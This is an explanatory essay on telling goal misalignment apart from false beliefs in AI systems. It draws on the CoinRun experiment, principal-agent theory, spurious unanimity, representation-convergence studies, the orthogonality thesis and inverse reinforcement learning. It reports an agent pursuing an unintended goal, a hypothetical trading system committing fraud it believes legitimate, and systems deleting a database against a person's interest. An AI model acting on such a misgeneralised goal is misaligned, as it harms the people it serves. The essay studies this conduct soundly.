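An agent that wanted the coin and believed it was by the wall would also run to the right, but a further experiment counts against this explanation. The CoinRun agent had an "actor", which chose its moves, and a "critic", which estimated how much reward was coming. The researchers made the end wall permeable. The critic's estimate was highest just in front of the wall, where the coin had usually been in training. An agent looking for the coin should have stopped there or come back. In all 114 cases in which the agent reached the wall, it ran through and kept going right.

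The critic seems to have had something like a false belief, since it predicted a reward that was not there. In 950 images from the game, its estimate was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the presence of a coin made no clear difference. But this false belief does not explain what the agent did, because the actor ran past the spot that the critic rated highest.

#### What a critic could still say

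A more serious objection is that the agent never learned what a coin was. *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper on the same game, reports that a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, against 55.50% for a baseline agent. The small improvement may have come only from avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends. A second agent used a method called concept extrapolation and kept learning in the test levels without reward information. It went back for the coin in a situation where the standard agent stayed stuck. On this view, the original agent failed because it did not represent the coin separately from the end of the level.

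This may well be how the agent came to have the wrong goal, but the goal was still wrong. Whatever concepts the agent had, it was acting to reach the right-hand side, while its developers wanted it to get the coin.

A sceptic could also question the word "goal". The definition in the 2022 paper does not require an inner representation of a goal or a "desire" to pursue it, only that the agent's behaviour can be viewed as performing some task well. By that standard, the language model Gopher had a goal too, which the researchers describe as asking the user at least one question before answering. After ten worked examples, each with two unknown quantities, it was asked to evaluate 6 + 2 and replied "What's 6?". "Habit" would describe this just as well, and perhaps also the CoinRun agent's tendency to move right. The experiments show that an agent can act skilfully towards an unintended target,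 but not that it wants anything in the way a person does.

### Misalignment as a problem of information

Intent alignment and the DeepMind categories both treat misalignment as a property of the AI system. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) instead treats it as a property of the relationship between the system and the people who delegate work to it. The idea comes from economics, where a "principal", such as a company's shareholders, hands a task to an "agent", such as its managers.

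Economists have found that an arrangement between a principal and an agent can fail because one side knows more than the other. The principal may be unable to see what the agent is doing, or to judge the agent's abilities before hiring them. Even when both can see what happened, a court may be unable to verify it. Conflicting goals need not cause failure if both sides have the same information, since the principal could in theory write a contract that made even a selfish agent serve them well. When information is unequal, an agent can do something the principal does not want even if their incentives match.

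On LaCroix's definition, a value alignment problem can arise when the system's objective differs from the principal's true objective, or when there is an information asymmetry between the system and the principal. A system with a perfect objective may therefore still fail people if nobody can monitor or verify its outputs. LaCroix adds that a system usually has many principals, who want different things.

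The stated aim of predictive policing, for example, is to reduce crime, but nobody can observe future crime, so developers train the system on arrest records. These are a better measure of where police have been than of where crimes happen. Heavily policed areas produce more arrests, so the system sends more police there. Residents of these areas are among the people most affected, but they have the least access to the system and the least chance of correcting it.

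The information condition is very broad, however. Patients know less than their surgeons, and most useful delegation involves a similar gap. LaCroix says only that a problem *can* arise from this asymmetry, so it is better understood as a risk factor than as a fault in the system. The definition also gives an odd result for the CoinRun agent. LaCroix uses an AI system's "objective" to mean the function that its developers wrote, because on this view the system has no values of its own. That function was correct in CoinRun. LaCroix assigns failures in unfamiliar conditions to the information side, on the grounds that people could not see what the system had learned. Better information might have helped the developers fix the agent, but the problem was the goal it was pursuing.

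The three approaches give different verdicts on the same cases:

| Case | Intent alignment | DeepMind's risk areas | Principal–agent definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joke at a funeral that nobody mentioned | Aligned | Mistake | Information problem |
| Apples for someone who prefers oranges | Aligned | Depends on the source of the error | Information problem |
| Trader that sincerely believes its fraud is legitimate | Depends on what it is trying to do | Misalignment | Faulty objective |
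| Agent that runs past the coin | Not aligned, if it can "try" at all | Misalignment | Information problem |

The first approach is the best of the three at keeping beliefs and goals apart, because it is the only one under which a false belief is never enough for misalignment. Its weakness is that nobody can observe "trying" directly. The DeepMind categories are more practical for a developer, who can look for misalignment by examining the model itself, without knowing where people will use it. LaCroix's definition is the most useful for a regulator or a member of the public, because it draws attention to who can inspect a system and who has a say in what it is for. But it is the least useful for working out whether a given harm came from a bad goal or from ignorance.

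### Measuring conflict across a group

If people want different things, a single system can't match all of their goals. Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents*, therefore measure misalignment across a whole group, which may include both people and AI systems. Their score is the probability that two members picked at random hold incompatible goals. If each member has one goal, and any two different goals are completely incompatible, the score is

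misalignment = Σ 2 × n₁ × n₂ / (N(N − 1))

where *N* is the size of the group, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of members who hold each of two goals, and the sum covers every pair of different goals.

Suppose four people and an AI scheduling assistant are choosing a day for a meeting. Three people want Monday, while the fourth person and the assistant want Friday. Six of the ten pairs are in conflict, so the score is 2 × 3 × 2 / (5 × 4) = 0.6.

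Now suppose that all four people want Monday and only the assistant wants Friday. The score falls to 0.4, even though the assistant now opposes everyone it serves. With 99 people against one assistant, the score would be 0.02. The formula treats all members alike, so it measures how divided a group is, and a low score is not evidence that the group's AI system has the right goal.

The full measure also allows for partial conflict, and for how much each member cares. The longer 2024 version of the paper applies it to a customer, a shop and the shop's recommender system. For groceries, their goals hardly conflict, and the score is 0.09. For household goods, the customer wants to avoid impulse buying, the shop wants to clear its stock, and the recommender's goal is to get as much as possible into the basket. The score is 0.42, and the two scores average 0.26.

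LaCroix would object to any such number for a complex goal. LaCroix argues that measuring how far a system's objective is from the true one would require a formal statement of the true one, which we could then simply give to the system. People can often tell which of two systems serves them better without a formula, so the argument goes too far if it means they never can. But it does identify the difficulty in the shopping example. The researchers chose the goals and the degrees of conflict themselves, including the 0.9 between the customer and the recommender, so the score can be no more accurate than those choices.

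The measure does not include beliefs. Kierans and colleagues adapted it from a model of how people's stances on a topic disagree, replacing the stances with goals. Two members with the same goal have zero conflict by definition, whatever each believes. The person with the old database and the mistaken system would therefore score 0, even though one would keep the database and the other would delete it. The measure also does not help anyone discover what a system's goal is, which the researchers leave as an open question.

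## Why neither difference implies the other

Suppose three AI systems must decide whether to delete the person's old database. They agree with the person that deletion would save 10, but each differs on at least one of the other two numbers:

| | Probability that it is in use | Loss if it is | Expected loss | Choice | Expected loss if all accept 0.2 | Choice then |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 0.2 | 100 | 20 | Keep | 20 | Keep |
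| AI A | 0.05 | 100 | 5 | Delete | 20 | Keep |
| AI B | 0.2 | 30 | 6 | Delete | 6 | Delete |
| AI C | 0.5 | 30 | 15 | Keep | 6 | Delete |

A disagreement in belief does not imply goal misalignment, because AI A has the person's goal but a different belief. Nor does goal misalignment imply a disagreement in belief, since AI B shares the person's belief and has a different goal. AI C differs from the person in both belief and goal but makes the same choice as the person, so someone who saw only the three choices would pick C as the system to trust.

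Now suppose good evidence persuades everyone that the probability is 0.2. A, like the mistaken system described earlier, now keeps the database, and B still deletes it. C had been overestimating the risk, which made up for how little weight it gave to the loss. With the right probability, C deletes the database. Correcting C's belief makes its behaviour worse and exposes a conflict over goals that was there from the start.

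The difference in goals affects the choice only when the agreed probability is between 0.1 and about 0.33. The person would delete the database only below 0.1, but B and C would delete it at anything below 10/30, or about 0.33. Everyone would delete it if they agreed on 0.05 and keep it if they agreed on 0.5. Different goals can therefore lead to the same choice, which is one reason why inferring beliefs and goals from choices is hard.

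### Spurious unanimity

Economists have studied cases like C's among people. In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (2015, written in 1997), Mongin calls agreement about what to do without agreement about the reasons "spurious unanimity". The paper criticizes the Pareto principle, which holds that if everyone in a society prefers one option to another, society should prefer it too.

Mongin imagines a poor country, L, whose people are considering a bridge to a rich neighbour, T. Some want the old way of life to disappear and expect the bridge to bring in an influx of goods and techniques that will destroy it. The rest treasure the old way of life and expect T's businesses to ignore such a small market. Both groups want the bridge, but Mongin argues that their agreement does not support building it, because their reasons contradict each other.

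The algebra is short. Let option *a* lead to outcome *c* if some event E happens and to *c′* if it doesn't, and let option *b* do the reverse. The difference between their expected utilities is then

EU(a) − EU(b) = (P(E) − P(not E)) × (U(c) − U(c′))

One person thinks E is more likely than not and prefers *c*, so both brackets are positive. Another thinks E is less likely than not and prefers *c′*, so both brackets are negative. The product is positive in each case, so both choose *a*.

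*Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) gives a numerical example in which two gentlemen agree to a duel that will kill one of them. Each values winning at 1, not fighting at 0 and losing at −5. If a man thinks he will win with probability *p*, he values the duel at *p* − 5(1 − *p*) = 6*p* − 5, which is positive only if *p* is above 5/6, or about 0.83. Each is at least 85% sure of winning, so both accept. They can't both be right, since their true chances of winning add up to 1. If they agreed that the odds were even, each would value the duel at −2 and neither would fight. The paper argues that society can't justify the duel by pointing out that both men want it, though it doesn't argue that anyone should stop them.

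Mongin shows that, in the standard theory of rational choice, whenever two people assign different probabilities and rank some pair of outcomes in opposite ways, there are infinitely many pairs of options on which they agree for opposite reasons. However, this result covers every option that one could describe, and it is not an estimate of how often a person and an AI system would meet such a case in practice.

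*No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2013) proposes a stricter test for when people's agreement to an option should count in its favor. Trade between people with different tastes is usually welcome because tastes cannot be wrong, but trade is more suspect when the parties hold incompatible beliefs, since at least one of them may be mistaken. The test therefore requires that some single belief, if everyone held it, would make the option attractive to all. The duel fails this test because no single probability gives both men a better than 5/6 chance of winning.

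The test requires only that some shared belief would support the agreement, so keeping the database would pass. The person and C would both keep it if they both assigned 0.5, and that is enough even though the evidence favours 0.2. The idea that tastes cannot be wrong also fits poorly with a system that is supposed to serve somebody. C's figure of 30 is wrong by the standard that matters, because the person would lose 100.

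Economists are still finding versions of the problem. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) considers people whose beliefs are too vague for a single probability, so each person has a range of probabilities. Spurious unanimity can cause problems even if everyone has the same range.

Agreement can also mislead when only beliefs are involved. In another of Mongin's examples, two people each draw a ball from an urn of black and white balls, then put it back. Each sees only their own ball. Suppose that one ball in a hundred is white, and that both people happen to draw a white one. Each is then asked how likely it is that they drew an even number of white balls between them. Each assumes that the other probably drew black, so both answer 0.01 and their divergence is zero. But an observer who hears both answers can work out that both balls were white, so the number is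 certainly even.

### The vaccine cases

Similarly, people whose representations appear aligned can make different judgements. Oktar and colleagues give the example of the claim that vaccines should be mandatory. Suppose two people both think that vaccines come from scientific research rather than the pursuit of profit. A researcher who measured only this part of their representations would call them aligned. But one trusts academic research and the other does not, so they assign the claim 0.8 and 0.2 respectively.

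In the opposite case, one person thinks vaccines come from scientific research and the other thinks they come from companies seeking profit. Each trusts the institutions they consider responsible, so both assign 0.8. Their judgements match even though their representations are misaligned.

The case with 0.8 and 0.2 is the weaker of the two, because the two people would not have appeared aligned if the researcher had also measured trust. More generally, Oktar and colleagues concede in a footnote that alignment would imply convergence if researchers could measure everything relevant to a judgement and the two people reasoned similarly.

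Convergence does not imply alignment, even with perfect measurement. Galileo and Urban had different models of the heavens but would still have made much the same predictions about eclipses. Divergence, however, always indicates some difference in what two people represent or how they reason.

In their 2023 draft, Oktar and colleagues made the bolder claim that divergence and misalignment are "neither necessary nor sufficient" for each other. In the published article, the relationship depends on how much of each representation the researchers measure, and misalignment causes divergence at the moment of judgement. The later version is more plausible, because if the draft were right without qualification, two people could have identical representations, reason identically and still reach different judgements, with nothing to explain the difference.

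Over time, the causation can also run the other way. In the article's example, a Republican disagrees with a Democrat about vaccine mandates during a debate, and later infers from this that they must value bodily autonomy. The disagreement changes how the Republican thinks about the subject.

The footnote also relies on the broad sense of "representation". In the narrower sense, which excludes values, two people could share every concept and causal link, expect a mandate to save the same number of lives, and still disagree about the mandate because one cares more about autonomy. Full alignment would then mean that people agree on factual claims, but not necessarily on what anyone should do.

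### Networks that perform alike

AI researchers can inspect the systems they study, so they can check whether similar behaviour comes with similar representations. Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022), in *Human alignment of neural network representations*, compared image-recognition networks with people. They measured how accurately each network labelled photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection. They also used people's choices of the odd one out among three pictures to test whether each network represented the same pictures as similar.

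The two scores were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.099. Larger networks and different architectures labelled the photographs more accurately but did not consistently match people's choices any better. The training data and objective affected that match much more. These networks are now old, but they were an early demonstration that a system can learn to give people's answers without learning how people organise the subject.

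A follow-up paper, *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024), found that one network represented lizards as similar to certain plants and fruits because the pictures had similar textures, colours or backgrounds. When the task was to pick the odd one out of three pictures from broadly different categories, the networks agreed with the majority of people only 36% to 57% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing.

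The researchers then trained the networks further on simulated human judgements. The networks' agreement with people rose to between 66% and 69%, above the 62% measured between people. The training also improved accuracy in 32 of 40 tests in which a network saw only one labelled example of each category. So the original differences in representation had mattered, even though some networks had already been as good as people at telling which pictures belonged to the same category.

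Tests like these cover only a sample of possible inputs, so two networks that perform alike might still differ on the rest. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by using very small networks. Each network takes the position of a pixel and returns its colour, so a single picture shows its response to every possible input.

Picbreeder, an experiment in which networks evolved without a fixed target, produced a network that draws a skull. Kumar and colleagues trained another network to draw the same skull. They used gradient descent, the usual method, which adjusts a network in small steps to reduce its errors. The pictures matched, but the networks produced them very differently. In the trained network, the information behind a single concept was split into disconnected pieces, and features that should have been independent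 interfered with one another. The researchers compare this to messy code that repeats the same logic in several places. The evolved network was much tidier. When they varied the connections inside the networks, the tidier ones were far better at changing one concept of the picture at a time.

This is a very clear case of complete convergence without alignment. It is less clear how much it applies to large AI models, which do far more than draw one picture. Kumar and colleagues hypothesize that such models have the same disorder.

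### Do capable models come to represent the world alike?

Convergence without alignment would matter less if it disappeared as AI models improved. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that neural networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. Its three reasons are that fewer representations can support many tasks than can support one, that larger models are more likely to find the best representation, and that neural networks tend to favour simple solutions.

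Huh and colleagues' main test compared vision models with language models, using 1,024 images from Wikipedia and their captions. For each image, they found the ten most similar images according to the vision model. They then found the ten captions most similar to the image's own caption according to the language model, and counted how many belonged to those ten images. Better language models had more matches, but the highest score was only 0.16 out of 1. They leave open whether that score shows strong alignment with some noise or poor alignment. They also accept that models cannot fully converge if their data contain different information, and that highly specialised systems might not converge at all.

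Later tests have narrowed the claim without settling it. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with up to 15 million images, and the score fell from 0.135 to 0.008. In a small collection, both kinds of model may match one car with another because nothing closer is available. In a large one, the vision model finds a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same make of car. The score between two vision models showed no such fall. Koepke and colleagues conclude that vision and language models share broad categories but organise the details differently. They also cite work from 2025 in which alignment between models depended on how much information the two kinds of data shared.

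*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* reports a different problem. Larger models can get higher similarity scores by chance, partly because they have more layers and researchers usually report the best match between any two layers. The study estimated these chance scores by shuffling the captions, then corrected for them. On CKA, a measure of overall arrangement, the correction reduced the correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to vision models from 0.86 to 0.45. When similarity was measured by shared neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. The paper concludes that models increasingly place the same items close together, but are not converging on the distances between them.

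Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plato to Aristotle* that these studies disagree partly because some of their measures are stricter than others. Two models can agree on which items are neighbours but fail a stricter test that compares distances. Searching for ten neighbours among millions of images is also a finer comparison than searching among a thousand, which explains at least part of the fall that Koepke and colleagues found.

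The correction for chance can cause problems too. In one family of language models, it turned a positive trend of 0.68 into a negative one of −0.85. When Shi and colleagues compared fixed layers instead of the best match, the trend kept its direction. They consider it an open question whether the overall arrangement is converging.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) separates relationships between items from exact distances. Its evidence includes agreement between models on the tree of shortest links that connects every item. Shi and colleagues found that about 88% of the links shared by two models joined an item to its nearest neighbour, so most of that agreement was the local agreement that other studies had already reported.

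There is good evidence for shared broad categories, but the evidence for anything finer is still disputed. These tests also mainly compare AI models with one another, and models could converge on a representation that people do not share. Even if people and AI systems had exactly the same model of reality, their goals could still differ. The two duellists could agree on everything about pistols, including the odds, and still each want the other to lose.

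### Beliefs that motivate

The database example assumes that an agent's probability and utility can vary separately. Mongin assumes this too, and suspects that spurious unanimity will arise in any theory that treats beliefs and desires as independent. Some philosophers deny that beliefs and desires are independent, and their main example is moral judgement. Someone who sincerely judges that it would be wrong to delete another person's records usually has some motive not to do it. If that judgement is a belief, and the motive necessarily comes with it, then holding at least one kind of belief requires having a particular goal. Two agents who agreed about what was right could not then have entirely different goals.

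The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume held that beliefs alone cannot move anyone to act. His followers have two replies. Some argue that moral judgements are not really beliefs and are closer to Stevenson's attitudes. Others accept that they are beliefs but deny that they always motivate. They point to people who know that stealing is wrong and don't care, or who are too depressed to do what they think is right. Their opponents answer that someone who is wholly unmoved has not sincerely made the judgement. This dispute has gone on for decades, and it would be rash to base a theory of AI systems on either side.

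The American philosopher David Lewis examined a precise version of the idea in "Desire as Belief" (1988) and its 1996 sequel. In this version, how much an agent desires something equals the probability it assigns to the claim that the thing would be good. Lewis argued that this conflicts with ordinary decision theory.

Let K be the claim that we will keep the database, and G the claim that keeping it would be good. Suppose an agent gives K and G a probability of 0.5 each and treats them as independent, so each of the four combinations of true and false has a probability of 0.25.

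1. The agent learns that at least one of K and G is true. This leaves three equally likely combinations, and G is true in two of them. Its desire to keep the database should therefore be 2/3.
2. The agent then learns that K is true. This leaves two combinations, and G is true in one. Its desire should now be 1/2.
3. But in the decision theory that Lewis used, the value of K is how good things would be if K were true. Learning K cannot change that value, so a fall from 2/3 to 1/2 is impossible.

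In 1989 the philosopher Huw Price replied that the desire should equal the probability that keeping the database would be good *given that we keep it*. With that change, the agent's desire is 1/2 both before and after it learns K, and the contradiction disappears. Lewis's argument therefore rules out one simple equation between desire and belief, but not looser connections between them.

### Goals that influence beliefs

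People often believe what suits them. A manager who wants to cut costs may find it easy to believe that nobody uses the old database. An AI system's goals may bias its beliefs too, as in Google DeepMind's example of a share-trading system that came to believe its fraud was legitimate.

Goals can affect beliefs even without self-deception, because they determine which facts are worth finding out. Suppose the person and AI B both start with a probability of 0.2 that the database is in use, and each can pay for a check that will show whether it is. Either of them would then delete it only if it was not in use, which gives an expected value of 0.8 × 10 = 8. Without the check, the person would keep the database and get 0, so the check is worth 8 to the person. B would delete the database and expect 10 − 6 = 4, so the check is worth only 4 to B. If the check costs 5, the person will pay for it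 and B won't, so their different goals will lead them to different beliefs.

This is a causal connection, which is weaker than an implication. Tall people tend to weigh more than short people, but nobody can work out a person's weight from their height alone. Similarly, if a system's mistakes always favour one outcome, we have some reason to suspect that its goals are misaligned, but this isn't proof, because the mistakes could also come from poor data.

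The best-known defence in writing on AI of the idea that beliefs and goals are independent is Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, from "The Superintelligent Will" (2012). The thesis is that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, meaning something an agent pursues for its own sake. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end. A system could therefore learn a great deal about the world, including what people want, without coming to want the same things.

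Bostrom's argument does not depend on Hume's theory of motivation. Even if moral beliefs motivate, a strong enough desire for something else could override them. A very intelligent system might also never form such beliefs, or might work so differently from a human mind that it has nothing we would recognise as a belief or a desire.

The most important exception to the thesis is that an agent's concepts limit the goals it can have, even if they leave many goals open. For example, a system too simple to represent one program depending on another cannot have the goal of protecting programs that depend on the database.

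The thesis is also only about which combinations are possible. If Bostrom is right, somebody could build AI C, but we can't infer from that how often ordinary training would produce such a system. Developers usually shape a system's beliefs and goals with much of the same data, so the two could be closely linked in practice.

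## What choices reveal about beliefs and goals

Suppose the person can watch AI systems decide whether to delete the old database but cannot question them. A mistaken system puts the probability that the database is in use at 0.05 and would lose 100 by deleting it if it is. A misaligned system shares the person's probability of 0.2 but would lose only 25. Both systems have an expected loss from deletion of 5, since 0.05 × 100 = 0.2 × 25, so both delete the database when the saving is more than 5 and keep it when the saving is less. The person therefore cannot tell which system has the false belief and which has the wrong goal by varying the saving and watching what they choose.

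These choices depend only on the product of the probability and the loss, so to tell the systems apart, the person needs something that changes one without the other. Suppose both systems become convinced by the access logs that the database is in use. The mistaken system will then delete it only for a saving of more than 100, while the misaligned system will delete it for anything over 25. At a saving of 50, the mistaken system keeps the database and the misaligned system deletes it.

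Observers rarely have that much control over what an agent believes. They usually have a record of what it did. The agent's beliefs and goals are identifiable if enough data of that kind would determine them uniquely, and whether they are depends heavily on what the observer assumes at the start.

### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

In machine learning, "inverse reinforcement learning" means inferring the reward an agent pursues from its observed behaviour. Economists study much the same problem under the name "dynamic discrete choice". *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) compares the two fields and describes the model they share. An agent in state *s* takes action *a*, receives a reward r(s, a), and expects to move to state *s′* with probability p(s′ | s, a). It values later rewards less, by a factor β for each step. Apart from random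 influences that the observer cannot see, it acts to get the highest total reward.

Many different rewards produce exactly the same behaviour in this model. Take any function *h* that gives each state a number. The following reward then fits the agent's choices as well as the true one does:

r_h(s, a) = r(s, a) + β Σ p(s′ | s, a) h(s′) − h(s)

Suppose a person always copies a database before deleting it. Let β be 0.9, and let *h* be 5 while the database and its copy both exist, and 0 otherwise. The new reward for making the copy is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 higher than the true one, and the new reward for the deletion that follows is 5 lower. Discounted back one step, that 5 becomes 4.5, so the two changes cancel. The person's behaviour therefore fits both someone who values copies only as a safeguard and someone who enjoys making them and then regrets it.

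The difference matters when circumstances change, for example if the copying program starts to fail half the time. A system that had learned the second reward would still gain 4.5 from each attempt but would face the later penalty only when the copy succeeded. Its net gain would average 2.25 per attempt, so it would keep making copies that the person no longer thought worth the trouble.

The ambiguity is worse if the observer doesn't know the agent's beliefs either. Rawat and Rust count 211 unknown numbers in the rewards, beliefs and discount factor of an agent with ten states and two actions, but an observer can learn only ten independent probabilities from its choices. Researchers fill the gap with assumptions, most commonly "rational expectations", which means that the agent's beliefs match the true probabilities. If the true probability was 0.2, an observer who assumed this about the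 mistaken system would attribute the effect of its false belief to its goal, and wrongly conclude that it would lose only 25.

If the goal is obvious, researchers can also infer beliefs from choices. Rawat and Rust cite work by Anderson and colleagues on professional tennis players, who can reasonably be assumed to want to win the game. The researchers fixed the reward at 1 for a win and 0 for a loss and placed some restrictions on the form of the beliefs. They could then infer how each server thought the direction of a serve affected the chance of winning.

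### Watching an agent in several environments

A single environment tests only some of an agent's trade-offs. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) asked how much an observer could learn by choosing the environments, as a psychologist does when rearranging a maze for a mouse.

Amin and Singh prove that an observer who can set how each action moves an agent between states needs only a small number of environments to identify the agent's rewards, up to their zero and unit. The remaining ambiguity is harmless because the zero and unit of a reward are arbitrary, as they are for a utility. The one exception to this result is an agent that finds every state equally rewarding, since it has no reason to choose one action over another.

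Rawat and Rust report a 2021 proof by Cao and colleagues that an observer can identify an agent's rewards, up to a constant, by seeing the agent in two environments where actions have sufficiently different effects. In the copying example, the reward with the extra 4.5 fits the person's behaviour while copying always works, but it predicts too many attempts once copying starts to fail. Observing the person in both situations therefore rules that reward out.

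Amin and Singh assume that the agent acts optimally in every environment, which it could not do reliably without knowing how each one works. Suppose instead that the mistaken system always estimates the probability that a database is in use at a quarter of its true value. If one database in five is in use, it estimates 0.05 and expects a loss of 5. If half are in use, it estimates 0.125 and expects a loss of 12.5. A system with correct beliefs and a loss of 25 would expect the same losses. Moving the mistaken system from company to company would not expose its bias, because it would underestimate the probability by the same factor at each one.

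### Why simplicity does not settle the matter

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) examine the general form of this problem. They call whatever connects an agent's reward to its behaviour a "planner". The planner includes the agent's skill at getting what it wants and all its failings, so a lasting false belief would be part of it. The observer tries to split the agent's behaviour into a planner and a reward.

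Without further assumptions, any reward is compatible with any behaviour, because some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward. A person who keeps the database may want to avoid the loss and plan well, or they may want the loss and plan so badly that they always do the opposite of what would cause it.

Scientists often deal with this kind of freedom by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would write the explanation out. They prove that three absurd explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be:

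- The agent wants nothing, and follows a fixed rule that lists what it does in each state.
- The agent receives a reward for whatever it in fact does, and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The agent receives a penalty for whatever it in fact does, and always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

Any explanation has to generate the behaviour, so it cannot be much shorter than a description of the behaviour. Each of the three explanations adds only a few symbols to that description. The same reasoning applies to a sensible account of what somebody wants. Putting a minus sign in front of both the reward and the planner gives an almost equally simple account, in which the person wants exactly the reverse and always fails to get it.

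The proof places no restrictions on the planner and assumes that the observer has complete knowledge of the agent's behaviour. It requires a programming language in which basic operations, such as reversing a sign, are short, as they are in most ordinary languages. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but do not prove, that a sensible account of a person would be more complex than the absurd ones, because it has to specify how strong each human bias is, and people disagree about which choices are biased. Even if this conjecture is wrong, simplicity cannot single out the sensible account, because adding the minus sign already produces an absurd one that is about as simple.

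People can work out what others want, and they often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about what reasonable behaviour looks like, which they could not have learned from observation alone. The theorem covers only what can be inferred from behaviour, so it doesn't rule out learning more by looking inside the agent. A researcher who can inspect a neural network may find that only one of two explanations describes what it computes, but would still have to decide which part of the computation to count as the goal.

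### Can bets measure a belief directly?

A bet seems to measure the probability an agent assigns to an event, even if nobody knows the agent's goal. Frank Ramsey discussed the method in 1926. A researcher could offer each system a ticket that pays 1 if the database is in use. The mistaken system would pay up to 0.05 for it and the misaligned system up to 0.2, so the researcher could tell which one has the false belief.

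This works only if the prize is worth the same whether or not the database is in use. In a 1971 letter to the statistician Leonard Savage, the economist Robert Aumann described a man whose beloved wife faces a dangerous operation. The man might prefer to bet on her survival than on a coin toss, even if he thinks the chance of winning is one half either way, because money would mean little to him if she died. Economists call such preferences state-dependent.

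State-dependent utility lets an observer trade probability against value freely. For any other set of probabilities Q that rules out none of the states,

Σ P(s) × U(a, s) = Σ Q(s) × [P(s) / Q(s)] × U(a, s)

The right-hand side describes an agent with different beliefs, whose utility in each state is multiplied by the ratio in brackets. For each action, this agent has the same expected utility as the agent on the left-hand side.

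A third system could believe, like the mistaken system, that the database is in use with probability 0.05. Everything it gains or loses counts 4.75 times as much if the database is in use, and in that case it would give up 25 to undo the deletion. It will pay 0.2 for the ticket, because 0.05 × 4.75 × 0.8 = 0.95 × 0.2, and it will delete the database for any saving above 5. It therefore looks exactly like the misaligned system to an observer.

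Even the access logs do not distinguish the misaligned system from the third system. Once they are certain that the database is in use, both delete it for a saving of more than 25, and they also make the same choices as each other when the evidence is weaker. Their choices would differ only if somebody could give both the same probability, between 0 and 1, that the database is in use, perhaps by letting a coin decide whether any program uses it. At 0.5, the misaligned system would delete it for a saving of more than 12.5, and the third system for more than about 20.7. But that test relies on another assumption about beliefs, that both systems accept the coin's odds.

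### The Jeffrey–Bolker framework

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker developed a decision theory in the 1960s in which the difficulty goes deeper. It gives both probabilities and values to claims, including claims about what the agent itself will do. The value of a claim is the average value of the ways it could be true, weighted by their probabilities. A single set of preferences over claims can then fit several pairs of probabilities and values, as in this example:

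| Claim | Probability | Value | Alternative probability | Alternative value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | 0.5 | 0 | 0.525 | 0 |
| Deleted, not in use | 0.4 | 10 | 0.46 | 8.7 |
| Deleted, in use | 0.1 | −90 | 0.015 | −600 |

In the original version, a deleted database has a 0.2 chance of having been in use. In the alternative, the chance is only about 0.03, but deleting a database in use would be far worse. Deletion has a value of −10 in the original and about −10.5 in the alternative, and keeping the database is better in both. There are three basic possibilities: the database is kept, deleted while in use, or deleted while not in use. The ranking of every other claim built from these, such as "either kept or not in use", is also the same in both versions.

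Abram Demski's essay "Probability is Real, and Value is Complex" (2018) explains this with a picture in which each claim is an arrow from the origin. The arrow's horizontal length is the claim's probability, and its height is that probability multiplied by the claim's value. The arrow's slope is therefore the claim's value, so the agent prefers claims with steeper arrows. A slight tilt of the whole picture changes every probability and value but leaves the slopes in the same order. On this view, preferences determine probability and value only together, and the division between them depends partly on how one draws the axes.

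This freedom disappears if the agent's values have neither an upper nor a lower bound, because any tilt would then reverse some arrow and make its probability negative. In 1999, the philosopher James Joyce proposed that the theory should use the agent's judgements of which claims are more likely, as well as its preferences. This addition is sensible for a person or an AI system that can answer questions, if there is reason to trust the answers.

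### Inferring beliefs and preferences together

None of these results makes inference hopeless, but they do show that it needs assumptions. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, put theirs into an explicit model. They describe an agent by its preferences, its beliefs about the world, how much noise there is in its choices, and how strongly it discounts the future. The agent may also be "naive", and fail to foresee its own temptations, or "sophisticated", and plan around them. The probability that it takes an action is proportional to

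exp(α × EU)

where EU is the expected utility of the action as the agent sees it, and a higher α means less noise. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each combination of traits after the observer has seen what the agent did.

The examples are set in a small town with a vegetarian café, two branches of a doughnut shop and a noodle shop. In one, an agent walks to the café by a long route that bypasses the doughnut shop on the shortest path. The agent may have been avoiding temptation or, if the noodle shop is closed, may have set out for noodles without knowing it was closed. The inferred belief and preference depend on each other. The route suggests that the agent likes noodles if it thought the noodle shop was open, but reveals nothing about noodles either way if it knew the shop was closed. The model keeps both explanations and assigns each a probability.

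In another example, the agent eats doughnuts on two outings and goes to the café on one. An observer who ignored temptation would conclude that it prefers doughnuts. The model assigns a probability of 0.59 to the agent preferring the café and giving in to temptation twice. This is not far above a half, and it depends a good deal on the model's assumptions. For example, it rises if the observer initially thinks the agent's choices are less likely to be noisy.

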